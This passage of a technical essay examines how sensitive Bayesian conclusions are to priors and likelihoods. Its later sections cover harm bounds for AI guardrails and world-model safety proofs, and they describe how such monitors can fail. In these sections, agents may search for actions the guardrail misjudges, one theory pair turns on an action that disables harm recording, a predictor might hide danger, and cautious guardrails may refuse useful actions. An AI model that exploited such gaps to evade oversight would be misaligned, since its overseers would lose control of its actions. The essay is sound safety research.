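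With no failures, every version of the analysis requires the same number of clean decisions, so the missing detail makes no difference. After one failure, the results differ. The table shows how many more clean decisions the monitor needs to regain 95% confidence when the failure comes after about 900 billion clean ones.

| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Number of failures only | about 9 billion |
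| Types of failure, with a floor for each type | about 10 trillion |
| Types of failure, with a floor only for the total | no number is enough |

The last row is infinite because the constraints permit a good monitor that makes only one type of error. If the observed failure is a false positive, then under the worst prior a good monitor makes only false negatives, so observing one false positive rules out a good monitor. An assessor who sees only "one failure", and not its type, will miss this possibility and may believe that the lower figure is conservative.

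Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. This is safe, but it has the same weakness as the last row, where the worst prior assumes something few engineers would believe. Evidence that each type makes up at least 1% of a good monitor's errors would limit this problem, because one observed failure could then count against a good monitor at most 100 times as heavily as a failure of unknown type.

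### Posterior sensitivity and likelihood sensitivity

The examples so far change the likelihood in specific ways. Gotoh, Kim and Lim give a general measure in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They consider a cost that depends on an unknown parameter and a future outcome. The posterior describes the parameter, and the likelihood describes the outcome for each value of the parameter. They then let each distribution move a small distance in the most costly direction. If ε and δ are the distances allowed for the posterior and the likelihood, then

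worst-case cost ≈ expected cost + √ε × posterior sensitivity + √δ × likelihood sensitivity

With a chi-squared measure of distance, posterior sensitivity is √2 times the posterior standard deviation of the expected cost given the parameter. Likelihood sensitivity is √2 times the standard deviation of the cost given the parameter, averaged over the posterior.

Suppose a car's weekly repair bill is normally distributed around an unknown average, with a known standard deviation of $3,000, and the operator starts with a flat prior on the average. After n weeks of independent bills, the posterior standard deviation of the average is $3,000/√n.

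| Weeks of data | Posterior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $1,414 | $4,243 |
| 900 | $141 | $4,243 |

As the operator collects more data, uncertainty about the average shrinks, so posterior sensitivity goes to zero. Next week's bill remains uncertain even when the operator knows the average exactly, and its distribution might differ from the assumed one. Likelihood sensitivity therefore remains, and the operator can reduce it only by choosing an action whose cost varies less. In the paper's example, a firm sets a price when demand is uncertain, and a lower price reduces both sensitivities but also somewhat reduces expected revenue.

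Likelihood sensitivity measures how much worse the outcome would be if the likelihood were wrong. It is just as high when the model is exactly right, so a high value isn't evidence of an error. Trusting a small posterior sensitivity is a more dangerous mistake. If the 900 weekly bills were nine bills, each copied 100 times, the calculation would still give $141 instead of the correct $1,414. Gotoh, Kim and Lim perturb the posterior and the likelihood separately, so their measure doesn't capture how an error in the likelihood has already distorted the posterior.

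### Why a power can't imitate these changes

Power-scaling the likelihood doesn't capture this either, because raising the likelihood to a power α only makes n clean miles count as αn. In the Klotz model with a known λ, setting α = 1 − λ is nearly the right correction for a clean record when failures are rare. But an assessor who only suspects dependence has a mixture of two models, which no single power can reproduce. The next table compares halving the weight of the record with a 4% doubt about independence, for the same car and claim as before.

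| Clean miles | Likelihood raised to 0.5 | 4% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 138 million | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| 1 billion | 99.95% | 95.3% |

At 69 million miles, the two relaxations of the failure model look identical. The company can recover by driving twice as far if the record has only lost half its weight, but if the miles may be dependent, further driving adds little and the company needs evidence about how failures cluster.

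The same limitation applies to a new city. An assessor could discount A's record by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, but with no other change, enough failure-free miles in A would always remove the need to test in B. If the assessor is instead 80% confident that B is no worse than A, the testing required in B never falls below about 161 million miles.

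## The brittleness theorems: when nearby models give opposite answers

The alternatives to the driverless-car model, such as clustered failures, differed from it in ways an engineer could describe. Much smaller differences can also reverse a conclusion. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan showed in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015) that two analysts can start from almost indistinguishable models, see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Whether this brittleness occurs depends on how we define "almost indistinguishable" and how precisely the instruments record the data.

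### Two distances between models

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If it is 0.001, their probabilities for any event differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The Prokhorov distance also stays small when values shift slightly. Two distributions are within ε of each other if, for every set of values, the probability under one is at most ε more than the probability the other gives to that set extended by ε in every direction. If one instrument always reads 0.500 and another always reads 0.501, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the maximum, but the Prokhorov distance is only 0.001.

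Neither distance limits the ratio of the two densities at a single point. Removing almost all the density from a very narrow interval can still leave a model close to the original. But Bayes' rule uses the density only at the observed values, so a change there can have an enormous effect on the posterior.

### One observation, two models

Owhadi and colleagues give an example with a quantity that varies between 0 and 1. The analyst wants to know its average and has one observation, 0.5. Model A has a parameter θ with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the density

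p(x | θ) = (1 − θ)(1 + 1/θ)(1 − x)^(1/θ) + θ(1 + 1/(1 − θ)) x^(1/(1 − θ))

Most of the probability lies near 0 when θ is small and near 1 when θ is large. The model is symmetric, so the expected average is 0.5 both before and after the observation.

Model B is the same, except that in a narrow gap around 0.5 it multiplies the density by one billionth for every θ below 0.999. If the gap is 0.0001 wide, the total variation distance between the models is at most about 0.000075, and before the observation both give an expected average of about 0.5.

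After the observation, the expected average under model B is 0.998. Values of θ above 0.999 had a prior probability of only 0.1%, and the observation is improbable under them, with a density below 0.001 at 0.5. But it is far less probable under nearly all other values, so the posterior probability that θ is above 0.999 is 99.9%. A mirror-image model would give an expected average near zero.

### The theorems and their conditions

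The general result for nearby models lets each distribution in the base model change by up to some small distance. Its main condition is that the probability of any single recorded value shrinks to zero as the recording gets more precise, which holds for most continuous models. For any allowed distance above zero, once the recording is precise enough, nearby models can give posterior values for the quantity of interest at either end of the range the base prior allows.

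This precision does not depend on the number of observations, because a single gap that makes one observation nearly impossible also makes the whole data set nearly impossible.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) proves a related theorem about priors that satisfy finitely many constraints. The constraints fix the prior distribution of certain features, such as the averages of x, x², ..., xᵏ. The theorem has two conditions.

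- For almost every combination of feature values, some distribution with those features gives the observed data as little probability as one likes.
- With some positive probability, the feature values allow a distribution that could have produced the data and that puts the quantity of interest close to its maximum.

Over the class of priors, the highest posterior value is then the maximum that the model class allows, and the lowest is the minimum. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the posterior expectation of its average can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 when the data are precise enough, no matter how many features the analyst has fixed.

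"Precise enough" can be extremely demanding. Owhadi and Scovel (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, derived a numerical version for a uniform prior on the first k features. If δ is the measurement error, the highest posterior expectation is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1))

The formula guarantees a value above 0.9 only when δ is below about one millionth for k = 1, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 2 and 10⁻²³ for k = 5. It is only a lower bound, so brittleness could begin at coarser precision. Owhadi and colleagues still infer from it that, at a given precision, fixing enough features probably restores stability.

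The theorems don't apply to the device with 100 failure-free trials, because each trial has only two outcomes. Suppose we perturb the uniform prior by moving each possible failure rate by up to 0.001, which changes the distribution of a single trial by the same amount in total variation. The posterior probability that the rate is below 1% then stays between 0.55 and 0.71, compared with 0.64 in the base model.

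### Do learning and robustness conflict?

Requiring every model to give the observed data a similar probability would exclude model B. Owhadi and colleagues tested this requirement on the probability that x exceeds 0.75, using priors that fix only the expected average of x, at 0.375. Before any data are observed, the highest probability under these priors is 0.5.

If every model gives the data the same probability, the highest value stays at 0.5, but the analyst learns nothing from the data. If the probabilities may differ from a reference by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, the highest value rises to 0.8, and a factor of 10 raises it to 0.99. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic.

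The probability of each observation may also differ from the reference by a factor γ. With n very precise observations, the upper limit is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). The table uses γ = 1.01, a tolerance of about 1%.

| Observations | Highest posterior probability that x exceeds 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99999 |

A 1% error in the likelihood can enter the posterior once for every observation, whereas a 1% error in the prior enters only once. This seems a more serious concern than the gap in model B, because few analysts know their likelihood to within 1% everywhere.

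Learning and robustness conflict when the alternative models can change how probable the data are under each hypothesis. But if the likelihood is fixed, learning usually makes the posterior less sensitive to the prior, as in the device example.

### Are the alternatives too contrived?

Nobody would choose model B before seeing the data, because its gap lies exactly where the observation later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors always depend on the data, as those for the driverless cars did. They add that it is hard to say how much dependence is too much without assuming the answer.

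The gap is still implausible, even though the reply is fair. If an analyst fixed the gap's position in advance, then under model A an observation would fall inside it only about once in 24,000 experiments. The likelihood of the actual observation is also about 800,000 times lower under model B than under model A. An analyst who gave the two models equal prior probability would therefore still get an expected average of 0.500. The worst case is so bad because the calculation considers each model separately and ignores how well each one predicted the data.

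Owhadi and colleagues argue that the number of damaging directions grows with the data, and that such models are not isolated curiosities. The results at the 1% tolerance support this. After 100 observations, the probabilities that the most and least favourable allowed models give the data differ by a factor of only about 7, which is too little to dismiss any of them. Yet the upper limit has already reached 0.88.

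Fixing the alternative in advance doesn't always restore stability either. Suppose the base prior excludes the true distribution, a second prior gives it a probability of one in a million, and the total variation distance between the two priors is at most one millionth. With enough data, the posterior from the second prior generally converges to the truth, which the posterior from the base prior can never do. This instability is useful because it reveals a fault in the base prior.

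### Rounding and stricter distances

Real instruments round their readings. If the observation of 0.5 is correct to two decimals, the value lies somewhere between 0.495 and 0.505. A gap 0.0001 wide removes only 1% of that interval's probability. The expected average then stays between 0.49 and 0.51 for all models within a total variation distance of 0.0001 from model A. The example therefore no longer works with rounded readings, as the theorem's condition on precision implies.

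It gives less protection in large samples. Moving 0.1% of a model's probability to data values that never occur multiplies the likelihood by 0.999 for each observation, or by about 0.00005 after 10,000 observations. Doing this only for some values of θ can decide between hypotheses that the data would otherwise support equally.

Another reply is to measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a model gives zero density where the original does not. But model B keeps a billionth of the density, and its divergence from model A is only about 0.0015. Owhadi and colleagues also object that discrete data cannot be used to verify that two models are close in this sense, and that the divergence between most pairs of models for unknown functions is infinite. Gustafson and Wasserman found that local sensitivity measured this way can also grow without limit as data accumulate.

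Limiting the ratio of the densities at every point excludes model B, although the table above shows how quickly even a 1% tolerance adds up. Requiring smooth densities also excludes model B. If the density near 0.5 can rise or fall by at most 10 per unit of x, a gap that takes it from 0.75 to almost zero must be about 0.15 wide and remove nearly 6% of the probability. An engineer may have good physical reasons to assume smoothness, but this extra assumption can be only partly checked against the data.

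### Conditioning on approximate data

Owhadi and colleagues suggest that analysts with limited information may need coarser models. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) keep the model and coarsen the data instead. They suppose that an ideal data set follows the model and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of it. To get their coarsened posterior, they condition on the ideal data being within some distance of the recorded data, and they put a prior on that distance.

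If the distance is relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) and has an exponential prior with mean 1/κ, a simple approximation is to raise the likelihood to the power κ/(κ + n). The data then never count for more than κ observations, however large n gets. Power-scaling also raises the likelihood to a power, but only as a diagnostic, whereas here the resulting posterior is the final answer.

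In their example, Miller and Dunson test whether a success rate is exactly 50%, giving that hypothesis a prior probability of one half. To tolerate corruption of about two percentage points, they set κ = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. The table gives the posterior probability of a 50% rate when the recorded share of successes is exactly 51% or 56%.

| Trials | Ordinary posterior, 51% | Coarsened posterior, 51% | Coarsened posterior, 56% |
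|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

Under the ordinary posterior, a one-point error in the records eventually counts as overwhelming evidence. The coarsened posterior does not respond to an error of that size but still detects a six-point difference. Miller and Dunson also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to data from two skewed clusters. As the sample grew, the number of clusters kept increasing under the ordinary posterior but stabilized at two under the coarsened one.

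Small changes in the data distribution, as measured by the chosen distance, cause only small changes in the coarsened posterior. But uncertainty never disappears, even if the data are uncorrupted. The analyst must also choose κ, and this choice can decide a safety case. For the driverless car, allowing for about one unrecorded death per 100 million miles means that a record with no deaths can never count for more than 100 million miles. That is enough for an assessor with 90% prior confidence, who needs 69 million, but not for one with 80%, who needs 144 million.

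The approximation also does not protect against model B. With one observation and κ = 1,250, the power is 0.9992, so the expected average stays at about 0.998. Conditioning directly on a value within 0.01 of the observation would remove the problem.

### Losses that limit a single observation

The ordinary likelihood is so vulnerable because it penalises a model by −log p(x | θ), which goes to infinity as the density at an observation goes to zero. Jewson reviews replacements based on other divergences. One is the β-divergence, which uses the loss

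−p(x | θ)^β / β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ p(z | θ)^(1 + β) dz

As the density at the observation falls to zero, the first term goes to zero rather than infinity. With β = 0.5, the gap in model B can change the weight of any θ by a factor of at most about 6, compared with a billion under the ordinary likelihood. The expected average is then 0.500 under both models.

Jewson, Smith and Holmes studied stability in this setting by comparing predictions, which works even when the models have no parameters in common, as is often the case. The analyst has to choose β, and loses some precision if the original likelihood was right. A loss also has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best-fitting parameter unchanged but narrows the posterior, so the analyst must also calibrate a weight on the loss.

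M-posteriors use a wide range of losses in this way. Marusic and colleagues measure their robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of observations that someone would have to corrupt to move the posterior arbitrarily far. For an ordinary normal model with n observations, the breakdown point is 1/n. With 100 observations and a standard normal prior, changing one observation from 0 to 10,000 moves the posterior mean by 99. The Huber loss grows only linearly for distant observations, so with a typical setting and a flat prior, the same change moves the posterior's centre by about 0.015, and the breakdown point is one half.

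With a normal prior and the Huber loss, the posterior cannot break down, even if every observation is corrupt. Marusic and colleagues rightly consider this undesirable, because a posterior that never moves far cannot reveal that the data are badly wrong. Their guarantees also concern changes in the data, while the brittleness theorems hold the data fixed and change the model, so a high breakdown point does not by itself rule out brittleness.

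According to *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026), these difficulties arise because robustness requires answers to change little under small changes in total variation, while the usual proofs that posteriors converge rely on the much stricter Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Limiting the power of the prior

An ordinary posterior minimises the total expected loss plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Because that divergence can be infinite, no amount of data can overcome a prior that excludes the truth. Generalised variational inference allows other penalties, and Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, use a bounded one, such as total variation. The total loss keeps growing with more data but the penalty cannot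 grow past its bound, so under suitable conditions on the loss the posterior converges to the best-fitting values whatever the prior.

That guarantee implies little about a finite sample. If the device has 100 clean trials and a uniform prior, and the penalty is the total variation distance itself, the minimising posterior puts 99% of its probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. The probability that the rate is below 1% rises from 0.64 to 1, and it would also be 1 under the pessimistic Beta(200,800) prior. For a safety claim, reaching certainty under both priors is much worse than being sensitive to the prior.

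To prevent such overconfidence, Mildner and colleagues suggest multiplying the penalty by M√n, where M is a constant the analyst chooses. For the device with a uniform prior, the probability is 0.91 with M = 1 and 0.38 with M = 10. The method makes the eventual answer independent of the prior, but the answer after 100 trials depends heavily on M.

### What a claim of robustness must specify

Owhadi and Scovel apply the worst-case approach to certifying safety. A system is safe if the highest failure probability over the allowed models is within the limit, and unsafe if the lowest exceeds it. Otherwise, the regulator needs more assumptions or information.

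If a regulator allows every model within a small total variation distance of the original and the measurements are very precise, the range of posterior answers is usually too wide to support a decision, however many tests the company runs. If the regulator also requires smooth densities and accounts for rounding, the same tests may be enough to decide. A claim that a conclusion is robust to small changes in the model therefore means little until the analyst states which alternatives are allowed and how the size of a change is measured.

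## Bounds on harm from AI: priors over theories of the world

Some researchers want AI developers to prove an upper limit on the probability that a system causes harm. Such a proof needs a model of how the AI's actions affect the world. If that model is a posterior over competing theories, the limit depends, sometimes strongly, on the prior and the likelihood. In a simple case with two theories, raising the prior probability of the harmful one from 1% to 9% multiplies the predicted harm by about ten and reverses the decision.

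### A proof inside a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about very capable systems, because testers may miss serious failures. They describe a family of proposals with three components:

- The world model predicts the consequences of the AI's outputs.
- The safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable.
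- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is a service that makes DNA to order. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier checks that the risk from each requested sequence is below a limit.

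The verifier takes the world model as given, so a flawless proof can still give the wrong answer about the real world. Basing the model on physics helps only partly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so researchers have to infer them from data. For complex settings, they suggest learning a distribution over theories by Bayesian induction, partly because ordinary machine learning is often confidently wrong in new situations. The verifier's bound is then computed from a posterior, so it inherits any mistake in the prior or the likelihood, and more data may never correct a mistake in the likelihood.

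Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for a wrong model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven to meet the specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof does not determine ε, so it has to be estimated from other evidence.

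They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the prior down, but a regulator will still want to know how much the bound would change under a different prior.

### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the analyst can give each theory a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where there are no agreed probabilities to give. Their formal definition allows for Knightian uncertainty by letting the world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action instead of a single one.

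They recommend this approach for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict with a model that is both accurate and understandable. A household robot's world model, for example, could include every path a person might take at up to 3 metres per second, without saying which paths are likely. The verifier must then show that the robot is safe for all of them. This is a worst case over a class, as in the driverless-car calculations, so there is no need to argue about probabilities inside the class. The boundary of the class is still an assumption, so the proof doesn't cover a child who runs at 4 metres per second. Raising the maximum speed would cover the child but leave fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe.

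### The cautious but plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on the probability of harm for use in a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if that probability is too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so the guardrail starts with a prior over a countable list of theories and updates it with data. Each theory gives a probability that the proposed action causes harm.

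The simplest guardrail averages these probabilities, weighted by the posterior. If most of the weight is on theories that wrongly predict safety, the average will be too low. Using the most pessimistic theory on the list would avoid this, but some theory will usually predict disaster for almost any action. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is pessimistic but still plausible.

For independent data, the bound comes from the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory gives. This is because the true theory eventually has the largest posterior, so another theory can have a higher product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

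An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The posterior on the true theory may therefore never approach 1, and unlucky observations can temporarily lower it. But the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%.

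The second guardrail uses this fact in three steps:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

If α is less than δ times the prior on the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list and the bound holds at every step.

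Both results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If that theory is missing, the theories that fit the data best can still be badly wrong about harm, especially if the data contain few harmful events.

### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, like the arms of a slot machine. Each action has ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten binary weights determines its average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by giving them all equal probability. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous.

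The experiment tested each guardrail over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, with different limits on the acceptable probability of harm. One guardrail used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory | Almost no deaths under strict limits, many when the limit was 10% per action |
| Posterior average | No deaths under strict limits, frequent deaths under looser ones, usually less reward than with the true theory |
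| Cautious theory for independent data | Very conservative |
| Ranked list, α near 0 | Refused almost every action, so few deaths and little reward |
| Ranked list, α near 1 | Refused few actions, so frequent deaths |

Even with the true theory, a 10% limit on the risk of each action does not prevent deaths, because the risks accumulate. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying.

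For middling values of α, the ranked list did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The formal guarantee is too weak to be useful at those values. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail refuses nearly everything. At larger α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of harm, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

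The simulation also gives the agent an ideal prior. It draws the hidden weights from the same uniform distribution that the agent starts with, so the agent's prior always includes the true theory and assigns it the right probability. The results therefore don't show how the guardrails perform under a bad prior.

### Two theories and a 0.5% limit

A bad prior can lead a guardrail to allow a dangerous action, as a smaller example shows. Suppose the guardrail considers a safe theory, under which the action never causes harm, and a harmful theory, under which it causes harm half the time. Their prior probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and the data are five times as probable under the safe theory. The posterior odds of the harmful theory are then (0.01/0.99)/5, or 1 to 495, so its posterior probability is about 0.2% and the predicted probability of harm is half that, about 0.1%. If the limit is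 0.5%, the guardrail allows the action.

The next table power-scales the prior and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. (The power α here has nothing to do with the share in the ranked list.)

| α on the prior | Prior on the harmful theory | Predicted harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.001% | Allow |
| 1 | 1% | 0.10% | Allow |
| 0.65 | 4.8% | 0.50% | Borderline |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.99% | Refuse |
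| 0 | 50% | 8.3% | Refuse |

The decision changes when the prior on the harmful theory passes 4.8%. Few people could defend a prior of 1% against one of 5% for a theory about how a new kind of AI behaves, so this approval is fragile. An analyst who looked only at the posterior on the safe theory could easily miss the problem, because halving α lowers that posterior only from 99.8% to 98.0%.

The other assumptions in the example matter less. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.5 increases the predicted harm only to 0.22%, and making harm certain under the harmful theory increases it to 0.20%. Before any data, the predicted harm is already 0.5%, so most of the assurance comes from the prior, as it did for the driverless car with 90% prior confidence. With enough evidence to favour the safe theory by 10 to 1, the action would pass under both the original prior and the one scaled by 0.5.

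The cautious-theory guardrail can be even more sensitive to the prior. Suppose the safe theory gives a 0.2% chance of harm instead of zero. Its product of posterior and harm is then about 0.20%, compared with 0.10% for the harmful theory, so the guardrail picks the safe theory and the bound is 0.2%. If the prior on the harmful theory is just over 2% instead of 1%, the harmful theory has the higher product and the bound jumps to 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only once there is enough data, and odds of 5 to 1 are clearly not enough.

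The ranked list is much less sensitive to the prior in this example, but only because the analyst sets the cut-off with the harmful theory in mind. With δ at 5% and a prior of 1% on the harmful theory, the cut-off has to be below 0.05% to protect against that theory being true. The theory's posterior is 0.2%, so it stays on the list and the guardrail refuses the action. It drops off only when the data favour the safe theory by about 20 to 1. If the prior on the harmful theory is 9.1% and the analyst adjusts the cut-off to match, the data have to favour the safe theory by about 22 to 1. In a long list, the cut-off has to be low enough for the least probable theory that might be true, and the guardrail then refuses far more actions.

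### Theories that nobody included

Suppose a third theory predicts all the data as well as the safe theory does but gives the action a 50% chance of harm. If the developers never thought of this theory, its prior is zero. Power-scaling leaves a zero prior at zero, so it cannot reveal the theory.

An analyst can include the third theory by using a contamination class, which reserves a small share of the prior for unlisted theories. Giving 1% to the third theory raises the predicted harm from 0.1% to 0.6%, and a share of 0.8% is enough to reach the limit. Even if more data of the same kind rule out the original harmful theory completely, the predicted harm stays just above 0.5%. The third theory predicts every observation as well as the safe theory does, so its share stays at 1%.

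Bengio and colleagues describe a plausible pair of such theories, in which one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when the system records it. The two predict the same observations as long as the records are accurate, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. They make different predictions about an action that would disable the recording. The guardrail's assessment of tampering therefore depends on the prior until tampering has happened. With a small enough α, the ranked list would probably keep both theories, which is an advantage over averaging.

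The analyst also has to limit how well an unlisted theory may fit. If such a theory could predict the data 100 times better than the safe theory, a 1% share would raise the predicted harm to 25%. Anyone can construct a theory like this after seeing the data, so without a limit the worst case is useless, as in the brittleness theorems. A reasonable compromise is to assume that no unlisted theory fits better than the best listed one.

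Extra computing power cannot replace a missing theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. With more computation, its answers should approach the correct posterior probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger.

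The 2026 guarantee is relative to the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge can be mistaken because of a bad prior, a misspecified model or too little data. Their theorem also uses the posterior to define which predictors are dangerous, and they leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. In the two-theory example, a predictor that reported its posterior accurately would give 0.1% under the original prior and 1% under the scaled prior. Longer training would not narrow the gap. The guarantee addresses deception by the predictor, which is a separate and serious problem, but not errors in the posterior itself.

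### Useful actions refused

Acting on the most cautious plausible theory can also block useful actions. If harm would be 500 times as bad as the action is useful, the action is worth taking when the predicted probability of harm is 0.1% but not when it is 1%, so the choice between the two priors matters. A guardrail that acts on the harmful theory's 50% probability would refuse any action whose possible harm is more than twice its benefit, including a great deal of ordinary medicine and engineering.

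*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that when danger depends on what a program does, no guardrail algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. The theorem covers all possible programs and doesn't show that a guardrail must refuse many harmless ones, so it doesn't rule out useful guardrails in narrower settings. Bengio and colleagues list a bound on overcaution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

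Relying more on a world model can make an AI agent less useful without making it safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a world model to predict the consequences of a language-model agent's actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agent's actions gave useful protection in some settings, but it could reduce the number of completed tasks and require much more computation.

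A prior that is slightly too optimistic about a few unusual actions could do more damage than its average error suggests. One reason may be that agents search for actions that look good. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so accurate predictions on average don't establish safety. For example, if a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

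### Universal priors and the Golden Handcuffs agent

A universal prior avoids omitting theories by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program can describe. An environment whose shortest description takes k bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so simpler theories start with more probability. That length depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine), and no language is obviously the right one.

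For prediction alone, the choice of language matters little in the long run, because switching languages changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the same is not true of AIXI, an idealised agent that picks actions to maximise expected reward under a universal prior. They built a "dogmatic" prior that makes the agent about 99% sure that any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, it observes the same things it would if the threat were false, so its belief in the threat stays at about 99%. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than about 1% of the maximum reward.

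Extra exploration would expose the false threat, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but it can be fatal if the threat is real. Leike and Hutter found no natural choice of language that would exclude such priors. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring the language to be easy to translate into some reference language, but concludes that the choice of reference language would still be arbitrary.

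Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, turn the universal prior's open-mindedness into a safety mechanism. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and possibly a lot to lose. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that the agent's own policy will never cause an event E before a mentor does, provided that

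L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Both depend on the chosen language. If a catastrophe takes 30 more bits to describe in one language than in another, and C is the same, L has to be about a billion times larger with the first language. One can always design a language in which a given catastrophe takes arbitrarily many bits to describe, so no fixed L protects against it in every language.

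The language has a much smaller direct effect on how often the agent needs help. The expected number of times it hands over control for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the weight it gives to the next step's reward relative to the current one, and w is the prior weight of the true environment. If that environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, ln(1/w) is 693. Another 30 bits raise it to 714, or by 3%. But if the developers also raise L a billionfold to keep the safety guarantee, this limit rises by at least as much. The main term in the bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors grows with L², so it rises by a factor of about 10¹⁸. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do far better.

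The guarantee also covers good events. If E is a result that no mentor could achieve, the agent will not be the first to achieve it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that some harmless actions also become unavailable. The exact agent is not computable, so for now the theorem shows which quantities matter but can't give a value of L for a real system.

### Published checks on priors about AI

No published world-model guarantee appears to include a prior sensitivity analysis. The slot-machine experiment varies the harm limit and the cut-off α but keeps the uniform prior. The Golden Handcuffs theorems contain the prior weight explicitly, so its effect is easy to calculate, but they don't compare alternative priors. This is a significant gap, since a short calculation in the two-theory example showed that changing the prior can reverse the decision.

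Bayesian studies of AI systems in use have begun to report such checks. *Echoes of AI* (2025) examined whether code written with AI assistance is easier for other developers to maintain, and ran its analysis with neutral, sceptical and enthusiastic priors. For completion time, the enthusiastic prior used a 55% improvement reported in earlier GitHub research. This design suits a disputed question because people on each side can see the result under a prior close to their own beliefs.

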